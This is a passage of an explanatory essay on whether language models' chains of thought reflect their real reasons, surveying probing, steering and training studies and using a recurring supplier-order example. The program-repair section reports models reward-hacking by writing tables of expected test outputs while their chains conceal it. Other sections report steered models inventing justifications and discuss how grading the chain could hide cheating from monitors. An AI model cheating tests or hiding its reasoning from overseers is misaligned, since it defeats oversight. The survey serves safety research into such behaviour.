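The measurements are uncertain too. Zaman and Srivastava report that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were mistaken and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated the first two tests on chains without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

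Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. They also accept that an incomplete chain can be informative, and describe a chain that omits a shortcut the model used as "lossy, not false". They are more critical of chains that rationalize a hint, because these present a decision process the model did not use.

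Whichever side is right about the word "faithful", a chain of steps can help produce an answer without showing all the model's reasons for it. If the professor's opinion changed the answer but no step mentions the professor, someone reading the steps will miss that reason.

The missing reason may still be detectable in the model's internal activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on these activations and could identify reasoning driven by a hint even when it was hard to detect from the chain of thought.

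## Is the action settled before the reasoning is written?

Researchers can also train a probe to predict the answer or action after the model has processed the prompt but before it has written any reasoning. If such a probe could predict that the agent would order from B, the five steps about the valves might only explain a choice the agent had already made. Some experiments have found such early decisions, while in others the decision seems to form as the model writes.

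### Reading and changing activations

Researchers call the vectors that a network computes for each token its activations. To build a probe for the valve order, an experimenter could give the agent several hundred similar orders and save one layer's vector at the last token of each prompt. The average vector for runs that end in an order from B, minus the average for runs that end in an order from C, gives a direction w:

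w = μ(B) − μ(C)

The probe scores a new order higher the more closely the agent's vector points along w. A common measure of the probe's success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen run ending in B scores higher than a randomly chosen run ending in C. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high AUC doesn't show that the agent has decided anything. The probe may have picked up a feature of the prompt that correlates with the decision. If the agent usually orders from the first acceptable supplier, for example, a probe that detected only the order of the list would do well. A network can also contain information it doesn't use. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma-2-9B strings of nested brackets and asked which closing bracket came next. A probe recovered the nesting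 depth with 82% accuracy, but the model answered none of the questions correctly.

To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change it. In steering, they add a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the agent towards B and a negative one towards C. If the agent's choice depends on this direction, its orders should change to match. Any large push can disrupt a network, so a good experiment also tries an unrelated direction of the same length.

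### Answers to yes-or-no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used probes of this kind on five small Gemma and Qwen models, which write a chain of thought when prompted but aren't reasoning models. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sport. The probe read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

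Answers were easiest to predict in advance on tasks that the models could do almost as well without a chain of thought. The AUC was at least 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where a chain of thought helped most on average. Writing out the reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

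Steering along the probe's direction reversed more than half of the models' correct answers. Steering along unrelated directions also reversed many answers, but the effect levelled off at around 50%, as would be expected if the steering made the model answer at random. The probe's direction always had the larger effect, and the difference was clearest in the largest model of each family.

When steering changed an answer, the model often either invented a false premise that supported the new answer or stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that when the conclusion didn't follow, the decision can't have come from the written reasoning. The invented premises are harder to interpret, because steering may have led the model to write a false premise that then produced the answer.

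Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token it wrote, so their result shows that the direction influences the answer during the reasoning, but not that the state at the colon had already fixed the answer. They also suggest that the direction represents a general concept such as "implausible", from which the answer follows in context. In the one reasoning model they tested, probes predicted the answer in advance with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

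### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied an action instead of an answer. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a set of tools (software that a model can call), and each model had to decide whether to call one. On two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, probes predicted this decision before the first token of reasoning. Their AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them.

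The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by its end. The decision they read before the reasoning matched the one they read at its end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have changed its decision while writing, or the early reading may have been wrong.

Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest steering setting with reasoning on, each based on 100 examples.

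| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a call | Steered towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions at all, so the effect doesn't come from disruption alone.

When steering reversed the model's decision, the model often justified the new one. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the same mismatch, then reasons that the user may want the song and that the right action is to set the volume to 100. Nothing in this reasoning reveals that steering led to the call.

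With reasoning switched off, the strongest steering reversed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. If the reasoning only explained a settled decision, switching it off should have made little difference. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered throughout the reasoning, so longer reasoning meant more steered tokens, and each steered sentence may have pushed the model further. The steering could therefore have worked partly through the text, even though its direction came from activations recorded before the model wrote any reasoning.

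### Stopping the model early

A simpler way to look for an early decision is to interrupt the chain and make the model answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues did. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over their datasets. It never changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions, and it hardly ever changed when the task was to select a tool. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

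On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer changed and soon changed back about three times per chain. Datta and colleagues treat these brief changes as noise and filter them out. They also tried stopping the model once its answer seemed to have settled, which saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%.

A forced answer shows what the model would answer if stopped at that point, which may be only a good guess. The hypothetical mathematics student who sees the answer at once, but hands in whatever the derivation gives, would appear on this test to have decided early. So even when the forced answer stays the same throughout a chain, the reasoning could still have changed the final answer if it had revealed a problem.

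In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with probes and with a reader of the text. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, both much larger than the models in the other experiments. Probes that read a single token's activations did little better than chance, so the researchers trained probes that combine the activations of all the tokens up to a given point. The reader was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It saw part of the chain and had to name the answer the reasoning model had reached, or report that there wasn't one yet.

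On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader could name an answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were deliberating. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance accuracy.

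The gap was measured by comparing how quickly accuracy rose over the chain for the probe, which uses the model's activations, and for the reader, which uses the text. A value near zero means that both rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227. On the harder questions, then, the text kept pace with the activations only in DeepSeek-R1.

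The reader's instructions discouraged it from solving the question itself, so it was bound to lag until the text indicated an option. The gap shows that the chain hadn't yet indicated the answer, but not that the rest of the chain had no influence. Some of the later text seems to reflect real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted a lot, though Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether they happened at the same moment as the shifts.

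### Reasoning from another decision

The grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues gives some of the clearest evidence that reasoning text can carry a decision from one prompt to another. They made 396 mismatched pairs, each joining the prompt from one decision to the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They cut off the borrowed reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and forced GPT-OSS-20B to choose a move.

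At all three cuts, the borrowed reasoning's move had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the prompt's move. When the model had 90% of the borrowed reasoning, its top choice matched that reasoning in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs. The rate was 98.5% in 396 control pairs, where the reasoning and the prompt favoured the same move. So the borrowed text usually outweighed the prompt, but the conflict still lowered the match rate considerably. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

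Even the first tenth of the reasoning had this effect, although it seldom recommends a move. In a typical chain, the model first mentioned a candidate move about 30% of the way through. Before its preferred move stabilized, about two-thirds of its sentences described the grid. The borrowed text may therefore have worked by giving the model a false picture of its position, from which the model then worked out a suitable move. This would favour decomposition, since a description of the situation could serve as a premise.

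Okcu and colleagues also followed 1,276 ordinary decisions by forcing a choice at many points in each chain. Most of these decisions formed during the reasoning, but well before they appeared in the text. Before any reasoning, the move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 if all four moves were equally likely. By the last quarter of the chain, this had risen to 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average before it stabilized, typically about halfway through. When a clear conclusion appeared in the text, it usually came several hundred tokens after that point.

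Steering did much worse here than in the tool-call experiment, producing the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction. But Okcu and colleagues steered only at the last dozen or so tokens of the reasoning before forcing a choice, while Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout. Replacing all the activations at those last tokens with ones from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of pairs. Steering may therefore have failed more because of how it was done than because of where the model represents the decision. The evidence also comes from one model in one grid, and the model was forced to choose before it could correct itself.

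### Whether to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a task closer to everyday work, in which an assistant follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They found that the decision came late. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning.

Before the reasoning began, a probe on the model's activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added hardly anything. The probe did no better a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but at the end its AUC rose to 0.976. On longer, complete conversations, the early activations improved modestly on the words alone, but the probe still predicted the decision much better at the end.

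The late jump may occur because chains of thought often state the conclusion in their last few sentences, where a probe could read it, and not because the model decides late. In a second experiment, forcing a decision after only the first half of the reasoning gave a different result from the full reasoning in 27.7% of cases, compared with 40.3% when neutral filler replaced all the reasoning. The first half must therefore have contributed something to the decision, even though the probe couldn't yet read the decision there.

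Mendi and Bent also looked for the reason behind the decision. Each conversation in this test called for one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. They tested which reason a probe would detect in 89 conversations where the model's written reason differed from the one the conversation called for.

| When the probe read the activations | Matched the written reason | Matched the reason the conversation called for |
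|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 25.8% | 34.8% |
| At the end of the reasoning | 40.4% | 20.2% |

The difference before the reasoning could easily be due to chance. The pattern was similar in a version of the model with further training that rewarded dependence on its reasoning, but not in a version trained only for accuracy, where the probe matched the written reason in 51.2% of cases at both points. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model mostly constructs its stated reason while reasoning. They also warn that a probe at the end may only recover the reason from the text the model has just written. The labels are also uncertain, because two people who sorted 120 chains by their stated reason agreed on only 38.3% of them.

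### Whether the model can decide without writing

The results of these experiments differ partly because of how hard the task is for the model. The early readings were best on questions that the model could already answer without a chain, and weakest on logic and graduate-level science. Model size had a similar effect in *Reasoning Theater*. On the same exam questions, a probe could read the answer early in the chain of the largest version of DeepSeek-R1, but in the smallest version the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain.

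Jia and Mu found that models followed an altered reasoning step to a wrong answer more often on harder tasks. But the easy and hard tasks had also involved different kinds of error, so Jia and Mu tested each kind of error on both easy and hard tasks. On easy school mathematics, Gemma-2-9B followed a changed number in 3.9% of cases and a false claim in words in 6.5%. On hard arithmetic, it did so in 64.5% and 18.6% of cases. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that a statistical model of 28,584 continuations could explain, which isn't the same as 98.8% of all variation.

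Difficulty here means how often the model answers such questions correctly, not how many steps they need. Among exam subjects with the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Global-facts questions presumably depend more on recall than on long derivations. If a model hasn't learned an answer, its output may easily follow the claims in the text.

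Some of the figures for hard tasks are probably too high. People who checked a random sample from a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the original labels. The checked rate was still higher than the 15% for exam questions and 0% for school mathematics. The addition experiments also suggested that a low rate doesn't prove the model ignored the step.

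The same choice can also be settled before or during the reasoning, depending on what training has taught the model to do in a single pass. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke up in nearly every conversation, including 98.9% of those in which it should have stayed silent, so it plainly couldn't do the task without writing. But after Mendi and Bent trained the same model to give its decision immediately, a probe could read that decision at the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.997.

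Reasoning-specific training may weaken the link with difficulty. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains got fewer of the exam questions right than Gemma did (52.4% vs. 74.8%), yet it also followed errors on them less often (2.7% of cases vs. 22.3%). Jia and Mu attribute its low rate of following errors to a stronger habit of checking. But they kept only its longer chains, so the two models' rates aren't strictly comparable.

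The contrast between tool calls and conversations may also come partly from how researchers built the tests. Mendi and Bent found that mixing conversations from different sources made early decisions look easier to read, because a probe could distinguish the sources. The BFCL test combined one collection in which the tools didn't fit the request with another in which they did, so a probe could have relied on differences between the two collections. Steering shows that the direction influences tool calls, but it doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy came from an early decision.

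### Late in the chain

If a model settles its answer partway through, later steps should matter less. Ye and colleagues tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and nested brackets. They altered one step, removed everything after it and measured the margin m by which the right answer's score exceeded that of its closest rival. The measure of influence was the percentage fall in this margin:

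100 × (m before − m after) / |m before|

A value of 100 means the lead disappeared. A negative value means the alteration made the model more confident in the right answer. Gemma's average value on PrOntoQA, the logic questions with invented words, was −52.5, even though the model got 99% of the questions right.

Ye and colleagues report that influence usually peaked 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and then fell, but the individual results are less uniform. In arithmetic, the peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8, and for nested brackets at step 9 or 11 of 12. On PrOntoQA, it came at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for the other two models, leaving no later steps where influence could fall. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low value late in the chain could mean either that the model ignored the step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

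Jia and Mu found that the influence of steps began to decline earlier than in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Models followed errors in 33.5% of cases when the altered step was a quarter of the way through the reasoning, 27.4% at halfway and 22.5% at three-quarters. Unlike Ye and colleagues, Jia and Mu let the model continue writing after the error, so an early error had more steps through which to spread. In both experiments, steps near the end often had less influence.

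### Refining or stopping an early choice

An action can be highly likely and still open to change. In the grid experiment, when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preferred move changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases. Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence in which the model seemed to double-check the grid and decide that its second choice was correct. This sentence switched the forced choice 62.5% of the time when the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95, and every time when the probability was below 0.7. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases overall.

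Suppose a probe predicted B before the agent wrote anything about the valves. Step 3, "B delivers on Thursday", might then have played no part in selecting B. But if the agent would have stopped on finding that B delivered the following Monday, the step still served as a check on the order. Later steps could also settle details, such as whether to split the order into two deliveries. So the steps can still affect the action after an early decision, but they may show why the agent went ahead with B without showing why it considered B in the first place.

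The reasons for the early choice may be missing from the written steps. They could include the certification rule, the user's remark in favour of B or a habit of taking the first acceptable supplier. A probe trained only to read "B" or "C" can't show which of these influenced the choice. An experimenter could certify C in the prompt, change nothing else and see whether the probe's early reading moves towards C. If it does, and steering confirms that the agent uses what the probe reads, certification influenced the choice before the agent wrote its first step.

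This is consistent with premise 1 of the argument for decomposition, because the network might have combined the rule with the facts about the suppliers in an unwritten inference. But it is a problem for premise 3, which requires the written steps to express the premises of that inference.

Knowing which facts the model has right may not be enough to recover those premises. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door as its preferred move changed. The preference changed 682 times, but at least one of these answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model may have been relying on facts that the questions didn't cover, such as the route to the goal. It may also have known the same facts throughout but weighted them differently.

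## Can a model be made to act only through its stated steps?

If the agent could place an order only by working from its written steps, an unstated certification rule could affect the order only by affecting those steps. Several research groups have tried to bring models closer to this condition. The earliest methods used only prompts, and later ones train the model or block part of its attention.

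### Answering sub-questions separately

In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model split a question into parts and answer each part without seeing the rest (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*). The model had the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

One question was whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model first lists sub-questions, such as what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is and how big a pouch is. It answers each in a fresh context that contains the sub-question but not the original question. It then uses those answers to update the list, and may add a sub-question about how big a Great Dane is. When it has enough information, it is given the original question again with all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses an option.

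For comparison, the model also wrote sub-questions and answers in a single context, where it could see everything. The results are averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions, 1,200 questions in all.

| | Ordinary chain | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
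| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means more reliance on the chain) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Most of the increased response to planted mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, since the increase appeared even when the model worked in a single context. Answering the sub-questions in fresh contexts partly protected the model from the user's suggestion. The protection was incomplete probably because the suggestion is still in the model's context when it writes the sub-questions and when it combines the answers.

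Greater sensitivity to mistakes may not be entirely beneficial, because a fresh context also keeps the model from seeing earlier mistakes when it answers later sub-questions, so it has fewer chances to notice and correct them.

The lower accuracy has a fairly clear source. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them. In other cases the answers supported more than one option and the model chose the right one without explaining why, so something other than the stated steps must have helped it choose.

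Later researchers changed the models themselves. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts from 2024. One trained models on reasoning chains selected for faithfulness, with limited improvement. The other, FRODO, used separate modules for reasoning and answering, but the answering module could still read the question.

### Training on the effect of a step

LIFT, the method that Swaroop and colleagues use to score steps by the fall in the answer's log-probability, is also a way of training a model:

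1. The model writes chains of thought for 1,000 questions.
2. The method scores each step as before, by having the model continue from an irrelevant fact.
3. It keeps continuations with scores between 0.5 and 8. Below 0.5, the model has usually ignored the fact or corrected itself.
4. It trains the model to write the reasoning that followed the substituted fact, giving more weight to continuations with higher scores. The fact itself gets no weight, so the model doesn't learn to insert irrelevant facts.
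5. It adds the correct answer to the higher-scoring continuations and trains on that too, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The comparison below is with versions of the same models trained only to answer accurately.

| Model | Arithmetic: effect of a step | Arithmetic: accuracy | Yes-or-no questions: effect of a step | Yes-or-no questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
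| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral lost nine percentage points on arithmetic, and the reported error ranges don't overlap.

The higher score is weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because the same score was used to select the training data. The truncation results are more persuasive, because the training didn't target them directly. For Mistral on arithmetic, the drop in the answer's log-probability after truncation grew from 3.95 to 5.32.

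Even so, LIFT trains a model to continue from a fact that doesn't belong in its reasoning, and leaves out most of the examples in which the model recovered. The added correct answers partly counteract this, since they may not follow from the disrupted reasoning. A model could score well either because it acts on its stated steps or because stray sentences easily mislead it.

### Blocking the route from prompt to answer

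CASE starts from a definition of faithfulness. With x for the prompt, r for the written reasoning and y for the answer, a process is faithful if

p(y | x, r) = p(y | r)

The prompt may influence the answer only through the chain. Once we know the chain, also knowing the prompt should not help us predict the answer. This condition is often called full mediation.

Wang and colleagues train a model towards this condition with four sets of examples:

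- The first contains ordinary questions, with sound chains and correct answers.
- The second has the same questions, but each chain argues for a wrong answer and the example ends with that answer.
- The third keeps the sound chains and correct answers, but adds to each question that an MIT professor believes a wrong answer.
- The fourth keeps the sound chains and correct answers but removes the questions.

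The model learns to write chains only from the first set. Training on the other three sets counts only the answer, so the model learns to follow a given chain without learning to write bad arguments.

CASE then adds an attention mask that stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question. They can still attend to the model's reasoning chain and, on multiple-choice tests, the options.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions and combined four measures of faithfulness into one score. CASE had the best score in all twelve combinations, by an average of 37% over the strongest competing method in each. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as that of those competitors. They also tested the training and the mask separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of easy science questions:

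| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes if dots replace the chain | Answer changes if the question changes but the chain doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

The mask accounts for most of the improvement, and much of that is to be expected, because a model that can't look back at the question has little information left when someone replaces its chain with dots. This shows that the answer now depends on the chain, but not that the chain states the considerations that shaped the answer.

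The mask also leaves an indirect route from the question to the answer, because the answer's tokens attend to the chain's internal vectors, which can carry information from the question that the chain's text doesn't express. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count such information as part of the chain's influence. Their mathematical guarantee therefore applies to those vectors, but a reader sees only the text.

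In a further test, the researchers deleted the question before the model answered, so it had only its written reasoning to work from. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points on one set of science questions and 1.2 on another. That reasoning apparently contained nearly everything the model needed to answer those questions correctly.

True-or-false questions were harder, because a model that can't see the question may not know which statement to judge. Wang and colleagues therefore masked only 80% of each question's tokens. Two of the three models became more likely to change their answer when the question changed and the chain didn't, which is the opposite of the aim. For Llama, the rate rose from 38.2% to 48.0%. With the whole question masked, the rate reached 65.0%, and accuracy was 71.4% instead of 76.6%.

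### Changing what training reinforces

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets out three requirements for a faithful chain. The chain must contain enough information to determine the answer, the prompt must add almost nothing once the chain is known, and changing the chain must change the answer. CASE's definition is close to the second requirement alone.

The methods in this paper apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and an update to its weights makes the rewarded ones more likely. The methods change only the update, not the responses or rewards. One method blocks attention from the answer to the prompt while calculating the update. Another allows that attention but stops the update from strengthening it. A third, CoT Gradient, lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the weight changes. The fourth, FACT, disturbs the prompt's internal vectors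 and trains the model to perform well despite the disturbance. The trained model can read the whole prompt when it answers, unlike a model under CASE's mask.

In one experiment, Google's Gemma 3 models had to repair faulty programs, and the reward depended on passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the table almost never appeared in its chains. With CoT Gradient, FACT or the first mask, the table appeared much more often, though the model kept cheating. The second mask had little effect on how often the table appeared.

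In another experiment, a small model trained on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training made the model follow wrong guesses more often without regularly mentioning them. All four methods made it mention the guess more often. The experimenters also changed the guess in the prompt or in the chain and compared the effects. With ordinary training, the answer depended more and more on the guess in the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the guess in the chain mattered about as much as the one in the prompt, or more.

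CoT Gradient also helped when hints appeared only in the test. After training with it on mathematics problems without hints, Qwen2.5-7B followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training, but about 90% of the chains that followed a hint mentioned it at least implicitly. Ordinary training made such mentions rarer.

These mentions don't always amount to stated reasons. In one published example, the model notes in its chain that the faulty program doesn't handle empty or single-line input, promises "a corrected version", and then writes out the table of test cases. A reader can see that the model is about to cheat, but has to work out that the table is there to pass the tests, because the model never states this in the chain.

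### A rule that acts at the moment of ordering

The valve order shows a problem with defining faithfulness as full mediation. Suppose the agent writes in its chain that C is the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday, and doesn't mention certification. As it writes the order, it attends to the operator's rule in the prompt and orders from B. Suppose also that, after this chain, it orders from C 2% of the time if the prompt contains the rule and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Full mediation requires these rates to be equal, so the order is unfaithful by CASE's definition.

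The rule is still a proper reason for the order. It affects the order in the way its content suggests, and the company wanted the agent to act on it. Like an exclusionary reason, it keeps the agent from choosing C because C's price is low. A human buyer who was about to order from C but stopped on remembering the rule would be following it properly.

If a mask like CASE's covered the rule, the agent might well order from C, unless the chain's vectors had retained the rule. If it did order from C, forcing it to act only through its stated steps would have removed a safeguard without adding an explanation.

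A defender can reply that the agent should have stated the rule. If it had written "C is uncertified, so it's out", the order would follow from the chain, and anyone checking the order could see why the agent passed over C. This is good advice when someone has to audit the agent's orders, but advice about what to write doesn't show that an unstated rule was not a reason. Zaman and Srivastava distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness, so they could say that the chain left the rule out without being false about the rest.

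The advice also becomes harder to follow as the instructions multiply. The prompt may specify a delivery address, a currency, a budget code and the order's wording, all of which influence what the agent sends. A chain that fully mediated the order would have to repeat them all. The agent could even copy the whole prompt into its chain. The definition would then be satisfied however the agent had chosen, because the prompt would add nothing to what the chain contains, but the reader would be no closer to knowing which instruction mattered.

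### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The writer nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that full mediation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chain of thought to reflect how a model reached its answer.

A model's stated steps can show its reasons even if it doesn't act only through them, because the same earlier process may produce both the steps and the answer. With an easy question, the model may already have the answer and a way to reach it before it writes the steps. The steps can then accurately describe its reasoning, even though the answer doesn't depend on them.

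Making a model's answer depend entirely on its chain of reasoning isn't sufficient, because the answer may depend on the chain in a way the reader can't see. The chain might seem to give one reason for the answer while its wording hides another, which the answer depends on.

Influences that shape the chain also pass the test, without any hidden code. If the user's remark in favour of B affects the order only through what the agent writes, the order is fully mediated, even though no step mentions the remark. The same is true of any cross-step reason that acts only by influencing which steps the agent writes, so blocking the route from the prompt to the action does not reveal such reasons.

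*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also questions whether full mediation is desirable. Suppose someone asks you which language is most common in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to say the last word. The true answer is still "French", even though "Italian" would fit what you were made to say. A model with a planted error in its chain is in a similar position, and a test of mediation penalizes it for giving the answer it would otherwise have given.

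A supporter of CASE can accept all this and still want mediation for practical reasons. A transcript that plays no part in producing the answer may be accurate now and wrong later, with no warning to the reader. If the answer depends on the text, an error in the text is more likely to show up in the answer. This is a reason to build mediation into some systems, but it doesn't establish that mediation defines faithfulness.

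### What a fresh context leaves out

Separate contexts have another drawback for decisions like the valve order. The agent might ask itself, "Which is the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday?" The right answer is C in a fresh context that contains the three offers but not the operator's instructions. The procedure removes the user's remark in favour of B, which could bias the answer, but it also removes the certification rule, because it cannot separate biases from instructions.

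The agent could instead ask for the cheapest *certified* supplier. The rule would then be back in the reasoning, where a reader could see it. The method's main attraction is that the agent has to state whatever it wants the separate answers to take into account. But this requires the agent to know in advance what will matter. If one answer reveals that B often delivers late, another answer should give B's promised date less weight, and a model that sees only the second question can't make that connection. The final step can still combine the two answers, but then some of the weighing happens there, outside the separate answers.

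### Rewarding the reasoning text

Rewarding a model for writing chains that look faithful could teach it to write such chains without changing how it makes its choices. If a grader gave the agent credit for citing the supplier rule, the agent could learn to write "B is certified" in every chain and still take the first acceptable supplier on the list. Similarly, if a grader marked down chains that mentioned cheating, the model might stop mentioning it and continue to cheat.

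OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that people inside and outside the company worry that changes in training could make it harder to detect misbehaviour by reading chains of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning.

This removes the direct pressure on the text, but some indirect pressure remains. In the program-repair experiment, the reward depended only on the tests, yet ordinary training still produced chains that didn't reveal the table. nostalgebraist expects unfaithful chains when training discourages the model from revealing its reasoning. The experiment suggests they can also arise when no reward depends on the chain's content.

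LIFT selects text by its measured effect, and the methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* change how the model learns from rewards for its answers. None of these methods rewards a chain for sounding honest. Counterfactual simulation training does reward the chain, but for helping a second model predict what the first would do if the prompt were different. An agent that always wrote "B is certified" would do badly on this test if certifying C made no difference to its orders. However, a chain could earn the reward without revealing a bias that none of the prompt changes used in training brings out.

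OpenAI accidentally let automated graders see chains of thought during part of the training of some recent models. It published an analysis arguing that this had not made the chains less useful for detecting misbehaviour, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Some accidental exposure may therefore do little damage, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if developers deliberately rewarded particular reasoning throughout training.
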